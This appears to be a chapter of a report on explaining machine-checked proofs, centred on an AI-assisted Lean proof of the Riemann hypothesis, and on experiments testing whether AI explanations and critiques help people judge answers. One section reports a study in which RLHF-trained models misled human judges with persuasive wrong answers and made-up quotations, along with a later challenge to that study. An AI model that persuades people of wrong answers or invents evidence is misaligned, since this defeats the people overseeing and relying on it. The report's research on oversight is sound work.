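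Leike doubted that people could reliably reject bad proposals without help. He noted that rejecting many good ones would be acceptable, since an AI can always write more. That helps only if bad proposals almost never get through. Leike based his optimism on a weaker claim, that people could evaluate proposals well enough if AI assistants showed them flaws they would have missed. A later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, gives the plan "a real shot" but considers failure plausible.

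## Explainers: making a machine-checked proof readable

Once a kernel has accepted a proof, readers no longer have to judge whether it is valid, but they usually also want to know why the theorem is true. An explainer is a person or system that restates an argument so that its intended readers can follow and check it. Mathematicians needed one on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper.

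### What an explainer has to do

A formal proof that 131 is prime can be long, even though the idea behind it is short. To get from the formal proof to an explanation that a person can follow, an explainer has to:

- remove whatever the conclusion doesn't depend on, such as the remainder of 2^17, if the prover worked it out and never used it;
- find the main lemmas, which here are that 130 is the smallest exponent that leaves remainder 1, and that every number from 1 to 130 is therefore the remainder of some power of 2;
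- put the lemmas in an order that shows what each one is for;
- name the ideas that keep coming back (number theorists call that smallest exponent the "order" of 2);
- restate each step at the reader's level.

A program can do much of the first job, because it can trace which earlier results each proof uses. The rest takes judgement, and how much to explain depends on the reader. A number theorist only needs to be told that 2 has order 130 modulo 131, while most other people need several paragraphs of explanation.

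### Turning formal proofs into text

The simplest explainer is a program with a stock phrase for each rule of logic. Applied to the proof that "A and B" implies "B and A", it might work like this:

| Part of the proof term | Text |
|---|---|
| fun (h : A ∧ B) => | Suppose that A and B are both true. |
| And.right h | Then B is true. |
| And.left h | Also, A is true. |
| And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h) | So B and A are both true. |

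The text is faithful to the proof as long as the stock phrases are right, and the method works on a proof of any length. But the text is about as long as the proof and gives every step the same weight, so a reader can't tell which steps are clever and which are routine.

Alpöge joked that a written version of his proof had passed 250,000 pages, and that its first theorem opened by noting that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2. According to Techno-Science (2026), he explained on November 23 that the page count was a joke and apologized for the confusion. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* nevertheless repeated it as fact. The joke was believable because a literal rendering of 17 million lines would be full of remarks like the one about 1/2.

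Programs can make such text shorter without making it less exact. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki (2026) runs a website where people can read machine-checked proofs in basic arithmetic and switch between exact formulas and a shorter notation. According to *Reading policy · transparent coverage*, a page from the same project, a program replaces part of a long formula with a defined name, then expands the name again to confirm that this gives back exactly the original. Among the formulas written with defined names, this reduced the number of very long ones from 279 to 85. However, the site has notes on the mathematics for only five theorems, and for the others it gives a guide to the proof's structure.

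### Seventeen million lines without a comment

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. About n/log n of the numbers below n are prime, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on the error in a more refined version of this estimate. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, had Claude Fable 5.2 write an illustrated introduction for beginners, which starts with the sum that defines this function:

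ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum is finite only when s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part of s is 1/2.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers unpacked Alpöge's files and counted 175,187 of them, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of the files contain the whole claim. One defines four statements that generalize the hypothesis to relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. The other proves those four and the original hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files.

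The Lean and Mathlib communities took one day to check the proof. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared "full confidence" in it and gave four reasons:

- The formal statement is the one already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two programs, one of them Comparator, had confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
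- Several checkers had accepted the exported proof, including two that come with soundness proofs.

The first reason means Claude can't have misformalized the hypothesis, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it for Mathlib more than a year earlier.

These checks established that the hypothesis is true but gave nobody an idea of why. According to Maier, on November 22 nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

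### Making the code shorter

Alpöge admitted that the code contained a lot of obvious junk, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*. Every file except the final one is imported by at least one other, so there are no unreferenced files to delete. Somebody on the forum Hacker News reported 204 such files, but the interactive map's author could find none.

That doesn't make every file useful, since a file can import another and use nothing in it. A program can go further and delete each theorem that the final results don't depend on. But this doesn't remove roundabout reasoning, because the results depend on that reasoning until somebody finds a more direct proof.

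Finding the direct routes meant rewriting the proof. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two editions made with Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, a reduction of 99.6%, and the readable edition has about 300,000. heise online's *Riemann hypothesis* reports 113,000 and 477,000 lines, including comments and blank lines. So about a third of each edition is comments and spacing for human readers. Claude wrote the explanations as well as the code.

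Both editions prove the same five theorems as the original. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checking the compact edition at the University of Waterloo, where six kernels accepted it in a run of about five hours. Andrew Sutherland at MIT checked both editions.

Shortening a formal proof is an unusually safe job for an AI, because the kernel will reject any simplification that breaks the argument. The kernel ignores comments, however, so it won't catch errors in them. Shortening a proof also often removes intermediate steps that a person would want to see. The edition meant for reading is four times as long as the compact one.

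### The argument in words

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Naskręcki's online atlas of the proof, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two more familiar stages that follow from it.

Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6. That zero would add a wave to certain running totals over the primes, and the wave's height would grow roughly like x^0.6. At x = 10^20, it would be about 10^12. The hard estimate limits a combination of these totals to only slightly above x^0.5, which is 10^10 there. This limit holds throughout certain long stretches of numbers, some of which start arbitrarily far out. In a stretch far enough out, the wave would push the combination above the limit, so there can be no such zero. The same argument rules out any other real part above 1/2. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4 and so on, any zero with real part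 below 1/2 would be paired with one above 1/2, so those are ruled out too.

Nearly all the difficulty is in proving that the ceiling holds. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes Rubinstein's 15-step summary, in which a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. A simple example is that a whole number divisible by 2^20 and smaller than a million must be 0. The proof builds its objects with a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to x, the chain has about √x links, so a sum up to 10^20 would need about ten billion. Alpöge credits Claude with this idea.

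Most of the early accounts went little further than this. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb says that at least ten appeared within 24 hours but covered only the top 15% to 20% of the proof. The theta lifts were buried under layers of argument that somebody had to work through one by one, and he thinks the most valuable ideas are probably in the deepest layer. First Proof's referees had found the same weakness in AI-written proofs.

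Fuller accounts followed, most of them written largely by AI models.

| Account | Length | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz, December 2 | 6 pages | A proof of the ceiling |
| Rubinstein, November 22 | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses that the ceiling depends on |
| Naskręcki, by December 1 | 1,155 pages | A complete independent review by people |
| rh-lean-roadmap project, by December 1 | 1,687 pages | A complete independent review by people |

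Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, evaluates a sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She proves that the Riemann hypothesis follows if a certain average of these values stays low enough, but says in her abstract that she doesn't derive that bound. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), she wrote the note with help from ChatGPT, so an OpenAI model helped explain an Anthropic model's proof.

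Rubinstein's draft, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, goes much deeper. It covers only the zeta function itself, and he aims for the style of classical number theory. He works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so the draft doesn't prove the inequality. He says which facts he has taken from the Lean code and calls the draft a work in progress.

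Slijepčević's group set out to translate the whole proof. Several dozen AI agents worked for four days on the hardest part, while mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep them on track. He says a professional mathematician could now read and check all of it, but would probably need several years. Mathematicians would like an account of the proof that is both short and complete, but so far there isn't one.

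### What mathematicians still don't understand

Slijepčević says that mathematicians already understand the key elements well. But International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, thinks no human yet fully understands the proof. Both could be right if different people understand different parts, as has been true of the classification of finite simple groups for decades, though the mathematicians who proved the classification at least understood the parts they wrote.

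The main open question is which ideas are essential to the proof. TecnoAndroid reports Maynard's point that proving a theorem is different from explaining why it is true, and that explaining it will require someone to isolate those ideas from an enormous formalization. Terence Tao stressed how long it will take to absorb the proof, and Shing-Tung Yau was confident that an explanation accessible to mathematicians is possible. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that he expects mathematicians working together to get a readable version below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000.

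Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Understanding AI attributes this to the proof's length, breadth and rough state. Slijepčević thinks a much shorter and more elegant proof has yet to be found, and says mathematicians agree that this one isn't it.

### Five pages instead of 17 million lines

Twelve days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic published a proof that hardly needed an explainer. It settled the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space to a point in the same space while respecting addition and scaling. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of that rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (the version of ordinary geometry with infinitely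 many dimensions) has an invariant subspace that is smaller than the whole space and contains more than just zero. The question is usually asked about complex spaces that aren't too large.

Claude proved that the answer is no by building an operator that has no such subspace. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) summarizes the construction, which starts from simple operators on finite-dimensional spaces that send everything to zero when applied enough times. Claude joined such spaces into larger and larger ones with very small disturbances, and took the limit. The paper then shows that an invariant subspace of the resulting operator would lead to a contradiction.

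According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), the paper is five pages long and the Lean version has 3,640 lines, less than a twentieth the length of the compact edition of the Riemann proof. The idea came from an OpenAI manuscript on a weaker version of the problem. Claude read the manuscript on November 5 and had a proof by November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read the argument and confirmed it.

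Machine-written proofs of famous conjectures can evidently be readable. This proof may have been easier to write down because a single counterexample settles the question, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is about infinitely many zeros. But two proofs are too few to show why some are readable and others aren't, and people may yet find a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Anthropic noted that no automatic check could confirm that the Lean statement states the invariant subspace problem and not an easier one. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) addresses this by unfolding every definition in the statement. The auditors also tested the word "closed". The problem concerns only closed subspaces, meaning those where points inside the subspace can't get closer and closer to a point outside it.

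Without that word, the answer would be yes. Take any nonzero point, apply the operator to it repeatedly, and collect everything you can get by scaling and adding finitely many of the results. The operator never takes a point out of this collection, which is too small to be the whole space. The auditors removed the word from the Lean statement and confirmed that Claude's proof then fails, as it should. They also mention the mathematician Cătălin Badea's written walkthrough of the construction, published within days.

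In 2023 Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a manuscript that reached the opposite conclusion. Both must contain an error, but CafeF points out that Claude's paper doesn't identify either one. A mathematician who found one of those arguments convincing would learn a lot from knowing which step fails.

### Wrong explanations of valid proofs

An explanation of a proof is also an argument, and usually nobody checks it. Suppose an explainer reads the certificate for 131 and writes, "131 is prime because 2^130 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 131." The theorem, the certificate and the remainder are all correct, but the remainder alone doesn't prove that 131 is prime. Dividing 2^340 by 341 also leaves remainder 1, and 341 is 11 × 31. The explainer has left out the other half of the certificate, which requires that smaller exponents such as 10 don't leave remainder 1. 341 fails this requirement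 because 2^10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341. A reader who trusted the explanation would wrongly conclude that 341 is prime.

This kind of error is hard to notice because nothing contradicts it. Readers may trust the explanation more than they should because the kernel has accepted the theorem, but the kernel checked only the formal proof. The readers who most need an explanation are also the least able to compare it with the code.

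After Alpöge's announcement, a wrong explanation misled people into doubting the proof. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* describes a critic who announced on November 23 that she had deciphered the code and that it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. The experts' checks all held up, but people with large followings had been sharing her claims since the first day. Few of their readers could have checked 17 million uncommented lines to see who was right.

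Automatic labels can mislead too. The interactive map sorts Alpöge's files by field of mathematics, using a program that guesses the field from the names in each file. Its guesses match a language model's reading of the same files only about half the time. The map's author discloses this and asks readers to treat another set of labels, written by a language model, as a guide. The long AI-written accounts of the proof are much harder to test this way, and a language model can make the same mistakes when explaining a proof as when grading one.

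### Tying the text to the formal proof

A blueprint is a written account of a proof that links each lemma to its formal version, usually with a diagram of which lemmas depend on which. People often write the blueprint first, as a plan for a formalization, but for the Riemann proof they had to write it afterwards, from the code.

Naskręcki's atlas includes a blueprint with 14 components and links to 107 definitions and theorems in the code. These are a tiny fraction of the nearly 1.5 million that the final theorems depend on, many of which come from Mathlib. The atlas also distinguishes what a kernel has checked from what its author has only read. Another volunteer's blueprint matches Alpöge's own timeline of the discovery to parts of the code, and the interactive map grades these matches as clear, plausible or weak.

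A link from the text to the code helps readers find the relevant code, but the two may still differ in meaning. To check, readers have to compare a sentence with a formal statement, which is as hard as spotting a misformalization.

Naskręcki's shortened formulas can be checked against the originals much more strictly than a prose explanation can, because a program can expand every abbreviation and compare the results exactly. This check works only for changes of notation, so a program can't expand an explanation such as "the objects are too divisible to be so small" into ten billion theta lifts.

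Another method is to turn the explanation's main claims into formal statements. The atlas says that the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis. Its author checked that implication separately in Lean, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption, and Lean accepted it. Readers can now be certain that the implication holds, even if they don't know how to prove the ceiling. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses are natural candidates for formalization too.

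Such checks need care, because a prover can ignore the condition when the conclusion is already a theorem. Lean would accept a proof of the false reason for 131 if it were stated as "if 2^130 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 131, then 131 is prime". But the general version, "if 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, then n is prime", fails at 341. The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, so any statement implies it, even an irrelevant one. The atlas's check is informative because it was done without the rest of the archive, so the proof had to use the ceiling.

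A harder test would be to give the explanation to a second system that has never seen the original code and ask it to write a formal proof. If the explanation leaves out a crucial idea, the system should get stuck. But a very capable system may supply the missing idea itself, as lenient graders do.

For now, checking the main implications separately seems most worthwhile. It takes far less work than formalizing a whole explanation, and it tests the claims readers are most likely to remember and repeat. Ordinary links are enough for the routine lemmas.

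### What an explanation adds once validity is certain

Hardly any mathematicians doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and many had already published results that assume it, so learning that it is true changed their beliefs about the primes very little. They valued the problem mostly for the ideas they expected a proof to need. Understanding AI quotes Tao, who said in March that a proof would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Saha likewise distinguishes knowing that a proof exists from understanding it, because people who understand it can extend it, make new conjectures and perhaps open new fields.

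But it may be possible to build on a proof before anyone has explained it properly. On November 29, nine days after the announcement, the company Axiom Math said it had extended the method to another family of functions, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number systems. An independent check the next day found that the code compiles and relies on three outside results, which it takes as axioms. People still have to confirm that these match the published theorems. An unexplained proof is probably less useful for finding connections to distant fields, because somebody has to recognize an idea they know in an unfamiliar setting.

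Explanations also show whose work a proof relies on. While translating the code, the Zagreb group found that some key steps use results by the Croatian mathematicians Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, though the code didn't mention them.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis and hasn't decided whether to award it. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of December 4 called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. It also said that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and that the rules are about both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. That seems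 reasonable for a prize meant to deepen people's understanding of mathematics, but it means the institute may deliberate for years over a theorem that is no longer in serious doubt.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had been working on the Riemann hypothesis without AI and had shown his work to colleagues months earlier. This attempted proof has the opposite problem, because Masullo can tell other mathematicians what he meant by any step, but they are still working out whether the proof is correct.

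## Whether explanations and critiques help people judge correctly

A clear explanation may make readers more confident in a conclusion without helping them judge whether it is right. Researchers test this by showing people correct and incorrect answers from an AI and counting how many they misjudge with and without help. The help can be an explanation, which argues for the answer, or a critique, which points out alleged errors in it.

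Good explanations and critiques should help people judge more accurately than they would alone. People with this help should also be more accurate than the AI alone, or there is little reason to involve them. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together beat both of them separately. They call accepting an AI's wrong answer overreliance, and good help shouldn't make it more common.

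The third test is needed because accuracy can rise while people accept more wrong answers. In this invented example, an AI gives 100 answers and 80 are correct:

| | Person alone | Person with explanations | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Right verdicts (of 100) | 70 | 84 | 80 |

With explanations, the person reaches 84 right verdicts, which beats both 70 and 80. But the person also accepts twice as many wrong answers, because the explanations made every answer more convincing. The same effect can lower accuracy on harder questions. If only 20 of the 100 answers had been correct, and the person had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the explanations would have lowered the person's accuracy from 70% to 51%.

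### Explanations that persuade

Early studies seemed to show that explanations helped people make better decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people recognized fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with help from the AI, which was right 87% of the time. They could have improved that much just by following the AI's advice more often.

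Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their experiments had 1,626 participants, with around 100 in each group. Some decided whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

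On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than people or the AI alone. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the beer reviews, the book reviews or the LSAT questions.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations did slightly better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to see. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, which made it a harsh test and a fair imitation of a fluent AI that can argue for anything.

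People's opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to its value. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the best explanations rated the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

### Explanations that people can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on those experiments, later proposed a reason for the disappointing results. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the answer easier to check, and that it doesn't matter much whether the explanation describes how the AI really reached its answer.

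They compare two uses of highlighting. In one, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. Reading that sentence settles the question. In the other, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can't learn that from the highlighted words and has to read the whole review, which is the original task.

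An explanation that makes checking easy can help even if the AI is usually wrong. Suppose an AI is right 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time alone can use its explanations to recognize every correct answer. The person accepts those answers and works out the rest, for an overall accuracy of 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%. A person can likewise check the certificate that 131 is prime, however often the prover has been wrong before.

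Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, people working with the AI did no better than the better of the two alone. In another three, they did do better, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. The explanation seems to have helped in the remaining five, which Fok and Weld say are the only five in which it let people check the answer. However, they sorted the studies themselves after the results were public, and it isn't always obvious whether an explanation makes an answer checkable.

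*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five controlled experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn path made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes but reduced it on the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. Following a line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a maze that size. When the AI described the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), which is tedious to check, people accepted its wrong answers about as often as when they had no explanation.

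In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers.

The mazes are an unusually favourable case. The simulated AI never hid its mistakes, and each maze had only one true exit, so a legal path to an exit proved that it was the right one. Fok and Weld point out that many questions can be checked in only one direction. For example, a legal path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. They also conjecture that if someone asks which of three exits is nearest, drawing the path to one of them won't help much, but drawing the shortest path to each will.

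### What newer models have changed

Language models now write explanations that are much more fluent than highlighted words. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds on people who couldn't check the answers. Reasoning traces, which are the working a model writes before it answers, and explanations written afterwards both made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This matches the 2020 result, and it is what Fok and Weld's argument predicts for people who can't check.

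*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result on LSAT questions. The model was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw an expert's explanation were right 55.5% of the time. Those who saw a language model's explanation instead were right 72.5% of the time, well above the model's own 60%. This last group was also the best of the four groups at correcting the model's mistakes, so the gain didn't come only from agreeing with the model more often.

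That is the clearest recent success for explanations, though the reported statistics imply a sample of only 80 to 90 people. All four groups also saw the model's answer, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would have done without it. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed to answer it, which may let readers check a good explanation line by line. The LSAT questions in 2020 also did, but their explanations were at most two sentences long, which may have been too short to expose a bad argument.

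A model can also tell people how to investigate its answer instead of arguing for it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), two groups used the internet to check long answers by GPT-4, and one group also got research guidance from GPT-4. The paper concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help judges who know that a system is usually but not always right. Such judges have good reason to trust the system's next answer, and that trust makes them less likely to notice its mistakes.

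### Critics

Critiques have an advantage over explanations, because pointing out a specific error gives the reader something to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to criticize short summaries of stories and articles. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. A reader can quickly check that against the story.

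People looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and made hard to notice. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. Because the writers had recorded what they planted, the researchers could check whether people found the real error, as Recchia and colleagues demand.

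The writers also judged whether each criticism was valid. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, at 73% without the critic's help and 71% with it, but people with help made more criticisms in total. The published figures imply that the critic's help raised the number of valid criticisms per summary from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Two years later OpenAI tried the method on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a critic, CriticGPT, partly on these bugs. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example.

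CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, partly because the contractors made fewer comments and some of them didn't know the software libraries involved. But both models also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems tended to include more real ones and more invented ones.

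Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote much more complete reviews than contractors alone, but their reviews had more invented bugs. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, theirs were about as complete and had fewer invented bugs, so the person's main contribution was to delete bad comments. That is useful, but it only partly passes the test, because the pair didn't beat both the person and the critic on either measure. The experiment also measured only the quality of reviews, not how often people reached the right verdict on a whole program.

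CriticGPT was also run on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. Part of that difference must come from which answers CriticGPT flagged, so it doesn't measure how much the critiques improved people's judgement. A critic that only helped people decide which answers to check would still be useful.

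Both OpenAI experiments used models that are now far out of date, and newer critics surely find more flaws. The newer evidence about people who read critiques is more limited. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested people on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. A small language model answered 46% of them correctly, and people answering on their own did worse than the models. People were right 53% of the time when they reviewed the model's answers, and 56% of the time when they instead reviewed its critiques of those answers. That still leaves them wrong 44% of the time, which is poor, and average accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers they accepted.

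A critique can also replace people's judgement. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small study in which four people rated a research paper using one detailed AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, who had written their own critiques, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish much, but when everyone reads the same critique, their agreement is weak evidence that the critique is right. This matters for any scheme that counts votes from people with the same helper.

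### Training a model on people's approval

The experiments so far used explainers that had not been trained on the judgements of the people evaluating them. But many AI companies train their models on human judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training rewards the first model for responses with high predicted ratings.

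In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers and could consult the text for three minutes. In the other task, 10 students with programming experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it.

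The model's accuracy barely changed in training, but people accepted more of its wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

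In the first row, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing between the two answers.

The judges spent at least as long on their decisions after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. But the trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge commented that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students judging them relied more on running tests, and faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote.

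When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the choice of reward had caused the problem. This result fits the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, in which training a model to convince a verifier that had learned to spot wrong solutions made the model's solutions easier for people to judge.

However, the finding has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they fixed these bugs in one of the three settings and trained a newer model, it did not exploit the reward, and its accuracy rose above 70%. The original setup had often given the model text that was cut off. When they restored this truncation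 and kept their other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, but it still didn't exploit the reward.

This undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such large effects, but it has less bearing on the results from human judges. The people in the original experiment saw those arguments and programs and accepted more of the wrong ones. Their judgments remain good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and that careful people may not notice. It is not yet known how often normal training causes this, and the programming result still needs a similar re-examination.

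*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some independent support to the general worry. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that got the top satisfaction rating rose greatly, to more than 80%. The model also made more unsupported claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague wording, and misled more often with literally true statements. The paper measured these changes in the model's language, but not how many wrong answers people would accept because of them.

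### When help works

The best-supported condition for explanations and critiques to help is that they point to a place where people can easily check the answer. The maze experiments tested this directly by varying how hard the explanation was to follow. Critiques that quote a line of code probably work for the same reason. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

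There is weaker evidence that showing people both sides helps them judge correctly. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, some people saw evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever the AI was unsure. They followed the AI's first choice less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve. People can know that an answer may be wrong without knowing which answer is right. Debates between AI models have helped most when one side could quote a passage that the judge hadn't seen, which also gives the judge something to check.

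Stating uncertainty can make people more sceptical without making them better at choosing what to doubt. In the 2026 LSAT study, adding probabilities to the model's answer raised the share of its mistakes that people corrected from 27.5% to 35%. But it also lowered the share of its correct answers that they followed from 62.5% to 55%, so their overall accuracy fell slightly. According to *PaperTrail*, other experiments have found that marking uncertain words reduces overreliance but often slows people down, and doesn't reliably help them tell good answers from bad ones.

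People presumably need enough time to judge correctly, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The official answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from people with no time limit, so the judges' three-minute limit was probably a large part of their difficulty. No judge had longer, so the experiment can't show how much more time would have helped. Motivation is better tested. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for solving a maze correctly from 1 cent to 50 cents, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. They also cite an experiment that made people think before relying on the AI, for instance by delaying its explanation. This reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more of the AI's correct answers and were no more accurate than people without an AI.

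Finally, the reader must be able to carry out the check. Fok and Weld connect this to older research on groups, which found that one member can convince the others of a correct answer if they know enough to recognize it, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Everyone can recognize a wall in a maze, but far fewer people can tell whether a lemma about theta lifts gives the bound that the next line needs. A critique that names the exact line won't help people who can't judge that step.

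Nearly all these experiments used tasks that take between a few seconds and an hour, so applying their results to explanations of long proofs is conjecture. A direct test would be fairly easy to arrange. Researchers could take a theorem that a machine-checked proof has shown to be true, plant errors in some copies of a written explanation, and ask mathematicians to find them with and without a critic. They could then count the errors the mathematicians missed and the correct steps they rejected.
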